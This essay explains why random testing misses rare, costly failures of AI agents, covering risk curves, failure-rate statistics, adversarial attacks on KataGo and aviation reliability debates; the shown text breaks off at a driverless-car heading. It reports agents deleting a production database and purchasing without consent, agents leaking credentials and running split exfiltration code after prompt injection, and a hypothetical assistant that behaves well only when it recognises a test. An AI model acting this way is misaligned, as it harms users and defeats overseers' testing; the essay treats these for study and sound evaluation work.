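# Worst-case and typical behaviour in agent testing: why random tests miss rare failures and how large their cost can be

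## What average, worst case and rare failure mean for an agent

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment to carry out a task. Examples are a program that plays a video game, a controller that keeps a robot on its feet, and a language model that reads a request and calls software tools until the task is finished. Developers usually test an agent by running it on a set of tasks and reporting an average, such as the share of tasks it completes. This average is a fair guide to ordinary use but a poor guide to rare, serious mistakes, because a few hundred test runs will probably contain none of them, and a single one can outweigh the benefit of thousands of good runs.

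*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two real cases of such mistakes. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database (the live one a business runs on) despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent bought something without the user's confirmation. The paper criticises accuracy scores because two agents can have the same score when one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other at random, or when one makes formatting errors and the other deletes files.

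### The terms

An episode is one complete run of the agent on one task. The case, written x, is the set of conditions the episode starts from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. The case was the shape of the track for the car and the starting posture for the humanoid. For a language-model agent, the case is the request plus any files, accounts and tools that come with it.

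The input distribution is how often each kind of case occurs, and it can differ a good deal between testing and use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues try to narrow this gap by having the new model write the next reply in de-identified conversations that people had with an earlier model.

A failure is an outcome that the tester defined in advance as unacceptable. The definition can be precise. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for aircraft that two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The failure rate p is the probability that a randomly drawn episode ends in failure, and n is the number of episodes.

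The value of p depends on both the agent and the input distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models gave extremely long or repetitive replies to prompts assembled from a second model's vocabulary. The rates varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and the researchers warn against treating any of them as the rate in real use.

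An agent either fails in a case or does not, while the cost L(x) measures how much harm it does in case x, as a number of zero or more. The average cost is the mean of L(x), weighted by how often each case occurs. The worst case is the highest cost over all cases the agent can meet, however unlikely. The worst-to-average ratio is the worst-case cost divided by the average cost. The 99% quantile is the cost that 99% of episodes do not exceed. The tail is the small share of cases with the highest cost or the highest chance of failure.

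### A low average with one expensive row

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its customer records, and each request the agent handles saves about $20 of staff time. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of request, and what the agent does | Episodes in 10,000 | Cost of each | Total cost | Chance of this cost or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update, done correctly | 9,400 | $0 | $0 | 100% |
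| Report in an unusual format, which comes out garbled | 500 | $2 | $1,000 | 6% |
| Change to one of two customers with the same name; the wrong record changes | 99 | $50 | $4,950 | 1% |
| Clean-up of test data with the live database connected; live data disappears | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| All requests | 10,000 | $5.60 on average | $55,950 | |

The average cost of $5.60 is well below the $20 of savings, and 94% of episodes cost nothing, but the last row accounts for 89% of the total cost. The worst case costs about 8,900 times the average. Even a tester who looks well past the average sees nothing alarming, because the 99% quantile is $2 and the 99.9% quantile is $50.

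Whether the agent is worth using also depends on how often the expensive request comes up, which is hard to check. If it came up five times in 10,000 episodes instead of once, the average cost would rise to about $25 and the agent would lose money. At either rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would more likely than not contain no deletion.

One graph, which Kaplan and Garrick (1981) call the risk curve in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, shows all of these quantities. The horizontal axis is cost, and the curve's height at each cost is the probability that an episode costs at least that much, as listed in the last column of the table. For the records agent, the curve starts at 6%, the probability of any damage at all. It drops to 1% after $2 and to 0.01% after $50, then stays almost flat until it ends at $50,000, the maximum possible damage.

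The worst case is the point where the curve ends, and the tail is the long, low stretch before it. If the tester defines failure as any cost above some threshold, p is the height of the curve just past that threshold. It is 6% if every cost counts as a failure and one in 10,000 if only losses above $1,000 do. To find a quantile, the tester starts with a height and reads off the cost. The average cost is the area under the curve. The part up to $50 contributes 60 cents, and the part from $50 to $50,000, where the height is one in 10,000, contributes the other $5.

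Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. An agent that cost exactly $5.60 on every episode would have the same average as the one in the table, but nobody would manage the two in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues, however, credit Kaplan and Garrick with the formula and use it in their safety score, which is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one, so an agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of episodes scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%. Because they see the danger of averaging, they keep safety out of their overall reliability figure.

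### Two sources of chance

So far each kind of request has led to one fixed outcome. With real agents, the outcome depends both on which task the agent gets and on what it happens to do in that run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, model this by drawing a task and then drawing one run of that task. Each task has its own success probability for a given agent, and the agent's overall success rate is the average of these probabilities over tasks.

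In their example, an agent gets one task 75% of the time and succeeds on it with probability 0.2. It gets another task 25% of the time and succeeds on it with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, the same as that of an agent that succeeds 35% of the time on every task. But if each agent attempts one randomly chosen task three times, the first agent succeeds all three times with probability 0.13 and the second with probability 0.04.

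The second draw exists because language models normally choose each next word partly at random. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that the same prompt can take a different trajectory tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still differed from run to run. They point to rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers.

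Results can vary widely between runs of the same configuration. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Between 18 and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail, depending on the configuration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of configurations, pooled over four tasks, finished in some runs and not in others. Among genuine attempts, repeating the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores. These figures measure ordinary success, and the share of variance from repetition may well be different for rare, severe failures.

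Confusing variation between runs with variation between tasks makes a test look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent tasks gave a standard error (the usual measure of an average's uncertainty) of 0.025, but the correct figure for performance on the wider population of tasks was 0.073. Extra runs make the estimates for the tasks already in the test more precise but add no information about tasks outside it.

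The line between the case and the run depends partly on what the tester can control. Uesato and colleagues treat whatever the experimenter can set as part of the case, and all the randomness in the agent and environment that the experimenter can neither set nor observe as part of the run. A slow website is part of the run unless the tester simulates it, which makes it part of the case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines ambiguous instructions as a cause of inconsistent results, along with chance in the model, changes in the environment and variation in planning. An ambiguous instruction is part of the case, although its effect appears as differences between runs.

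The same choice affects the meaning of L(x). If runs of the same case end differently, L(x) is their average cost, so a case can have a modest L(x) even if one run in a million is ruinous. A tester who worries about the single worst run has to include the run's randomness in x.

### Few bad cases, or many slightly bad ones

With two sources of chance, agents can have the same small failure rate for different reasons. For example, a brittle agent and an erratic agent can both have p equal to one in 10,000. The brittle agent fails every time on one case in 10,000 and never on any other. The erratic agent can fail on any case, but does so in only one run out of 10,000. A test that draws a fresh case for every episode and runs it once cannot distinguish the two agents, however large n is, because each episode has the same chance of failure under both.

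Telling the average, the worst case and a rare failure apart requires the failure probability of individual cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed query makes a model produce a given behaviour. The paper derives three measures from it.

- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. Once the bad case is among them, it is 1 for the brittle agent; for the erratic agent it stays at one in 10,000.
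- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is one in 10,000 for the brittle agent and zero for the erratic one.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. Over 10,000 randomly drawn queries it averages 63% for both agents.

The two agents call for different tests. Uesato and colleagues point out that the quickest way to see a failure is to run the agent repeatedly on the case where it is most likely to fail. For the brittle agent, a tester who knows that case needs one episode, compared with an average of 10,000 when choosing cases at random. It is therefore worth putting a lot of effort into finding bad cases instead of repeating harmless ones. The erratic agent is equally likely to fail in every case, so the tester still needs 10,000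 episodes on average.

Searching through the actions an agent might take in a single case can help when the agent is erratic. Lin and colleagues built such a search for language-model agents and tried it on prompts where four models had all behaved safely when each took its most probable next word at every step. Even the large Llama model that did best on these prompts had an average safety score of 0.88, meaning that about 12% of the action sequences the search explored were unsafe. The search favours unsafe sequences, so the 12% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in use, but a single run per prompt had revealed no unsafe behaviour.

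The two agents also need different remedies. A developer can block the request that makes the brittle agent fail, or retrain the agent on it. Filtering requests doesn't help with the erratic agent, so the safeguard has to apply to its actions, for example by requiring confirmation before any deletion.

Real language models seem to be a mixture of the two. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have non-zero elicitation probabilities below 1%, even among queries that the model nearly always refuses. But much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

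### Three questions that testers confuse

Kaplan and Garrick define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. For an agent under test, the questions are whether a failure exists, how often it occurs, and how much harm it does. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

A single example is enough to show that a failure exists, so the tester searches for one. Corso and colleagues call this falsification. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the system has no failures. Only a proof covering every possible case could do that, and they note that such proofs are hard to scale to large systems. There may also be failures that nobody thought to define. Kaplan and Garrick address this by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and asking what probability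 it deserves, which gives people a specific number to debate.

An example of a failure gives almost no information about how often it occurs. Red teaming, in which testers or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave, deliberately moves away from the ordinary input distribution. Eshra and colleagues point out that its results show where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. Random testing can estimate the rate if failures are common enough to appear in the test. For rarer failures, testers need special methods for estimating small rates, and if the agent will run far more often in use than in the test, they also need a forecast. Corso and colleagues also describe the task of finding the most likely failure, which lies between search and estimation. Developers can use the result to decide what to fix first, though many less likely failures may add up to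 a higher rate.

*What does it cost?* A low failure rate can still be far too high. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash that is the car's fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that causes more than one crash per 100 million miles is then not worth deploying, and a test showing at most one crash per million miles is far from enough to justify deploying it. The cost of a failure therefore determines the rate that the test has to establish. Evaluators need to estimate the cost of the failures already found and, for unseen failures, work out how far the average cost limits the worst. The decision to deploy depends on all three answers and on the agent's value when it works.

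## Why the costliest cases lie far from the typical ones

The records agent's most costly outcome was also its rarest. The same is often true of real agents, partly because of how developers train and test them and partly because users and opponents choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. But some costly failures are common.

### A sorting program that random tests cannot catch

Quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, is a useful first example because its average and worst cases can be calculated exactly. The program picks one item, called the pivot, compares every other item with it, and splits the list into items smaller and larger than the pivot. It then does the same to each part until nothing remains to split. The amount of work is measured by the number of comparisons. The simplest version always uses the first item as the pivot.

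If the items arrive in random order, the pivot is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. Splitting a list of n different items takes n − 1 comparisons, so the average total C(n) satisfies

C(n) = n − 1 + (2/n) × [C(0) + C(1) + … + C(n − 1)].

The solution is C(n) = 2(n + 1)H − 4n, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For a million items this comes to about 24.8 million comparisons. (The common approximation 2n ln n gives about 28 million.)

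If the list is already in order, the pivot is always the smallest item left, and each round of comparisons removes only the pivot. The total is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2, or about 500 billion comparisons for a million items. This worst case is about 20,000 times the average. At 100 million comparisons per second, a list in random order takes a quarter of a second and a sorted list takes 83 minutes.

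Tests on random orders will almost certainly never reveal this worst case. The number of comparisons has a standard deviation of about 650,000, so nearly every run is within 10% of the average. The chance that a random order produces the worst case is one in a number with more than five million digits. But sorted lists are common, because people often re-sort a list that another program has already put in order. If one list in 1,000 is already sorted, the average in use is about 525 million comparisons, 21 times the average in the random test.

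Programmers can repair quicksort by having it choose each pivot at random. It then averages 24.8 million comparisons on any list, sorted or not. It could still need 500 billion, but only if its random choices were extremely unlucky. The repair turns a brittle program into an erratic one with a negligible failure rate, but few agents can be fixed so neatly.

### Frequent failures disappear first

Suppose a developer runs an agent on 10,000 randomly drawn episodes and permanently fixes every fault that appears. A fault that occurs in a share q of episodes goes undetected with probability (1 − q)^10,000. This probability is about one in 22,000 for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, 37% for one that occurs once in 10,000, and 90% for one that occurs once in 100,000. The faults that remain are therefore nearly all rare, however much harm they do. In practice, some repairs don't work and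 others introduce new faults.

Training has a similar effect. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a program that learns by playing against itself will tend to have already found its most obvious weaknesses and learned to avoid them. They studied KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human.

KataGo still had one serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by placing stones on every empty point next to it. KataGo misjudged large groups that formed a closed ring. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, thinks the network counts the empty points around a group by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours, as he explains in the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can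 keep circulating, so the network counts the same points repeatedly.

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails on rings is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training games contain too few counterexamples to correct it. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

### Failures that need several conditions at once

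For the records agent to permanently lose live data, five conditions might have to hold in the same episode: a user asks for a clean-up, the machine has access to the live database, the agent's account has permission to delete, somebody has turned off the confirmation step, and the last backup failed. If each condition holds in one episode out of 20, and they are independent, all five hold in (1/20)^5 of episodes, or about 3 in 10 million. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 0.3% chance of including one. A service that runs 100 million episodes would have about 31 on average.

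The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has a more extreme example, in which an action is catastrophic only if 20 features of the network are active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is 10^-40.

These small numbers depend heavily on the conditions being independent. An office that connects test machines to its live database is probably also careless about permissions and backups. If the first condition holds in one episode out of 20, but each of the other four then has a 50% chance, all five coincide in one episode out of 320. That is 10,000 times as often as if they were independent, and an ordinary test would find it.

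KataGo has a weakness of this kind too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that an opponent could induce KataGo to give away two stones as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture, and KataGo loses a large part of the board. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer explains that similar shapes are reasonably common in real games but usually harmless because the moves come in a different order, and that the exact version of the repetition rule almost never affects the right move. The mistake requires the shape, the order of moves and the rule together, and KataGo's predictions in these positions did not change when the developer switched the rule.

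### Dates, scale and long episodes

Some cases can never appear in a test because the test cannot produce their conditions. For example, an agent that sets a renewal date by adding one to the year will go wrong on 29 February, and a tester who runs it in June will miss the error unless they change the clock.

Scale can have the same effect. Suppose a tool returns at most 1,000 records at a time, and a company asks its agent to delete every account that is missing from the customer list. In a test with 300 customers, the agent does this correctly. With 40,000 customers, the tool returns only the first 1,000, and the agent deletes the accounts of the other 39,000. Repeating the small test would not reveal the problem, because 300 records never exceed the tool's limit.

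Long episodes are also hard to cover with tests because the agent's own actions help decide what it meets next. With ten possible actions at each step, 20 steps allow 10^20 different sequences. Longer episodes are more likely to reach unfamiliar situations. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to one, about 63% of 100-step episodes will reach at least one. The agent is more likely to make a mistake in these situations because it had little practice with them in training.

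*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that appears late. The researchers tested eleven agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model access to files, a command line and a memory that lasts between sessions. In one test, the user asked the agent to read an old operations manual and remember its conventions. The researchers had planted conventions in the manual that called for documents to include complete configuration files and connection details. All eleven agents saved the conventions. The user next asked for a routine summary, and nothing leaked, so a test that ended there would have recorded no failure. When the user then asked for a guide for a new team member, every agent put login credentials in it.

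In another test, the researchers split a program for stealing data into harmless-looking pieces and supplied them over three turns. When the user asked the agents to run the result, ten of the eleven did. Over three runs, attacks spread across several turns succeeded at least once in 51.3% of cases, compared with 40.9% for attacks in a single user message. The attack techniques also differed, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap.

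### Opponents choose the cases

Random testing can underestimate how often a harmful case will occur, because it assumes that cases arrive by chance. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may explore inputs that developers never considered, and may search for harmful ones with more resources than the developers had. A case that would occur by chance once in a billion episodes can then occur every day.

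Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes. The researchers trained a new blocker against that runner, using less than 3% of the runner's training time. It won 86% of episodes without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing them disrupted the runner's movements. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes.

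Unusual behaviour alone was rarely enough to win this game. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes, although such opponents won 30 to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. Most strange cases are harmless, so a tester who adds random oddities may still miss the harmful ones.

These robots were not especially capable, so Wang and colleagues tried the approach on KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal numbers. It learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

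The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed. The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

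This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions (called "visits") before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, when a move can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can beat the adversary, however. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

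Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Those years of ordinary play were in effect a very large test, but with the wrong input distribution, because dangerous rings arise naturally less than 0.1% of the time by Wu's figure. The 97.3% applies to an opponent that steers every game towards a ring.

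### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from ring positions. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved network, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was training on many more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. For the second, they put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack it and KataGo learned to resist. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly.

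*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines transformer layers with the older kind. When the original adversary played from 24 openings that already contained a ring, it succeeded in 23.9% of games against this network and 70.4% against a comparable network without transformer layers.

| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Win rate after new training against the defence |
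|---|---|---|
| Some training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2023) | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Close to zero | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Close to zero | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Mixed network | 23.9% from ring openings | Not tested |

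Each defence in the table made the original attack less successful, but every one that faced a newly trained adversary lost a large share of games to it. KataGo's developer gives a likely reason in *Beyond the Board*. Rings differ in size, in the groups inside and around them, and in the number of empty points each group has, so the number of possible situations is enormous. An adversary stops searching once it finds one or two that work, and training against those does not protect against most of the others.

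The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The vision transformer's defeat is also evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the weakness to KataGo's type of network. The shortage of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play too.

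KataGo now has stronger networks based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The notice includes no results against ring attacks. The Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. Given what happened to the vision transformer, a stronger network is not enough evidence that the weakness is gone.

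Language-model agents have a similar problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewords such instructions until they get past the agent's defence. If a developer retrains a detector on the reworded attacks, the benchmark can repeat the process against the new detector. The defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to each tool may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent might accept a bank account number from its user but never from a web page, however the page is worded.

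### Agents that recognise a test

A test can contain the same requests as real use, in the same proportions, and still be unrepresentative if the agent behaves differently when it recognises the test. The agent could recognise it from invented customer names, an empty mailbox or a suspiciously convenient set of passwords.

The Alignment Research Center discusses an engineering assistant that has harmful aims and behaves well in training so that it can act on them later. Searching for bad inputs would rarely expose it, because the search looks like a test. This is a theoretical argument about what a capable system might do. The Center adds that even a system that was very good at recognising tests would sometimes mistake one for real use, so its failure rate in tests would be tiny but not zero.

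An agent that can detect tests may fail far less often in them than in real use. Suppose an agent detects 99% of test episodes and never fails in those, but fails in one of every 1,000 episodes that it does not classify as tests. Its measured failure rate will be one in 100,000. If it never misclassifies real use as a test, its failure rate in use will be 100 times as high. Running more test episodes makes the measured rate more precise but does not correct this error. Building tests from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, should leave fewer clues, though tests of an agent with tools also need convincing files and accounts.

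This can matter even when an agent has no harmful aims. If an agent learned in practice environments where deleting files had no consequences, it might mistake a real system for another practice environment and delete files there too.

### Expensive failures can also be common

None of these mechanisms makes a rare failure serious. Patching removes frequent faults whether they are minor or serious, and most of the faults that remain may be minor. The agent that miscalculates a date on 29 February might only send one letter a day late. KataGo's ring mistake is rare in ordinary play, but it loses one game, the same as any other losing mistake.

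Severe failures seem rare partly because of selection. A company that sees its agent delete customer data every week will repair or withdraw it, so the agents that stay in use have few failures that are both frequent and severe. A new agent, or an old one with new permissions, has not been through this process. A few dozen ordinary episodes may be enough to reveal a severe failure in such an agent, so it makes sense to run them before searching for unusual cases.

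Ma and colleagues provide some evidence on how frequency relates to severity. They wrote 786 attacks using standard techniques for manipulating language models and 726 using techniques specific to agents, such as spreading an instruction over several turns or planting it in a file. They ran each attack three times on each of the eleven agents. On average, 22.9% of the standard attacks succeeded at least once and 8.9% succeeded in all three runs. For the agent-specific attacks, the figures were 47.4% and 21.8%.

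A language model also graded the safety of each run from 1, for severe consequences, to 5, for fully safe behaviour. The average grade fell from 4.23 for the standard attacks to 3.66 for the agent-specific ones because more cases failed, and failed more consistently. When Ma and colleagues grouped the cases by how many of the three runs had failed, the two kinds of attack had nearly identical grades within each group. A tester using these results to estimate expected harm should therefore assume a higher failure rate for the agent-specific attacks, but the same harm per failure.

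Cases that failed in all three runs were usually serious, with 89% graded below 3. This is partly a result of the grading, because a run usually gets a better grade when the attack fails. The grades also stop at 1, so a leaked password and a loss that would ruin a company can get the same grade. All of these rates come from deliberate attacks, not ordinary use.

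## How much a random test can show

A random test measures how an agent performs in ordinary use. The tester draws n cases independently from the input distribution, runs the agent once on each and counts the failures. The count is usually zero for a rare failure, but it can also be zero when the failure rate is surprisingly high.

### What a clean test rules out

If the failure rate is p, each episode avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and all n episodes avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The earlier figure for the chance of missing a rare fault comes from the same formula.

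When a test of n episodes finds no failures, the tester can set an upper limit on the failure rate p by finding the rate that would give such a result a 5% chance. That rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

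The 95% describes the method. If p were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. This doesn't mean p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 clean tests and then uses the agent for 10 million episodes. The tests support only p < 0.0003, so up to 3,000 failures in use would be compatible with them. If each failure cost $50,000, like the records agent's deletion, the total would be $150 million. The true number of failures could also be zero, since clean tests set no lower limit. To support a claim of less than one expected failure in those 10 million episodes, the company would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of episodes in use.

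A test with a few failures still gives a limit, but a higher one. One failure in n episodes supports p < 4.7/n, two support p < 6.3/n, and three support p < 7.8/n.

These limits assume one test of one agent. A developer who keeps changing the agent until some version passes has many chances to pass by luck. If 14 versions each fail at a rate of 3/n, each has about a 5% chance of completing n episodes without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is about 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%.

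### Measuring a rate takes far more episodes

To compare two agents or work out an expected cost, a tester needs an estimate of p itself. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by n. When p is small, the standard error of this estimate is about √(p/n), and the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. To keep the error within 10% of p that often, 1.96 × √(p/n) must be at most 0.1 × p, so n must be at least (1.96/0.1)²/p, or about 384/p. The tester therefore has to see about 384 failures, however long they take to appear.

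| Failure rate | Clean episodes needed to rule out a higher rate | Episodes needed to measure it within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 38,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.84 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 384 million |

The results in the middle column are also harder to achieve than they look. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 episodes has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. An agent with one-tenth that failure rate will still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

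The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Measuring that failure rate by random testing would therefore take about 42 million episodes, 140 times as many as were used to train it.

### The odds of another clean run

A company may care less about p than about whether the next stretch of use will be free of failures. Bayesian statistics can give a probability for that, but the tester must first choose a prior, which states how likely each value of p was before the test. The usual way to express ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

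Averaged over all these values, the probability of n clean episodes is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of 2n clean episodes is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing 1/(2n + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that n clean episodes will be followed by another n:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

By the same reasoning, after n tests without a failure, the chance that the next m episodes are also free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of running another 10 million episodes without a failure is about one in 1,000.

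Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the software's reliability and sees it run for some time without failing should give it even odds of running for the same length of time again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

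A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the agent fails more than half the time, which is far too high for an agent good enough to test. But a more sensible prior can make the test count for less. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent cannot delete live data at all, and a 50% chance that it does so once in 100,000 episodes. After 10,000 clean episodes, the chance that it cannot delete live data rises only from 50% to 52.5%, because an agent with the fault would pass the test 90% of the time.

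Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example. Someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, has to more or less believe that figure before testing starts. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior belief, and they argue that a prior this strong needs scientific support of its own.

### Two arguments from 1993

The demand for these calculations came from civil aviation. Some aircraft equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, and manufacturers were increasingly building such equipment around software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that no statistical test could establish a probability that low.

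A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. A tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years.

Developers can repair faults as they test and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but reaching the aviation target this way would still take far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time using data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the target requires about 3 × 10^-15. The trend line reaches this after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault before the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

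Progress slows this much because the frequent faults disappear first. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. This is a bigger problem for an agent built on a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the repair.

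Engineers can also get high reliability from parts that sometimes fail by using several and taking the majority answer. If three programs each give a wrong answer on one input in a million, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish that the errors are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

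According to Littlewood and Strigini, part of the reason is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. If instead all the failures fall on a difficult 2% of inputs, where each program is wrong half the time, both fail on one input in 200. The same applies to an agent whose actions need a second model's approval. The tester has to run the two together to show that they rarely fail together, and that test is as long as before.

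Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who started out knowing nothing about it should give it a 92% chance of succeeding again, which is far too low to establish very high reliability. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They conclude that even if developers achieved such reliability, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

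Most AI agents do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and many can be tested faster than aircraft software. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets the aviation target if it receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They set such systems aside because flight controls are nothing like them, but some office agents are closer to this case. If an episode takes ten minutes and 1,000 copies run in parallel, 3 million episodes take three weeks. If none fails, the result supports a failure rate below one in a million.

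Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They thought its basic message still held, but denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that once a test is long enough, the main doubts are whether the test equipment is sound and whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

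### What driverless cars have shown

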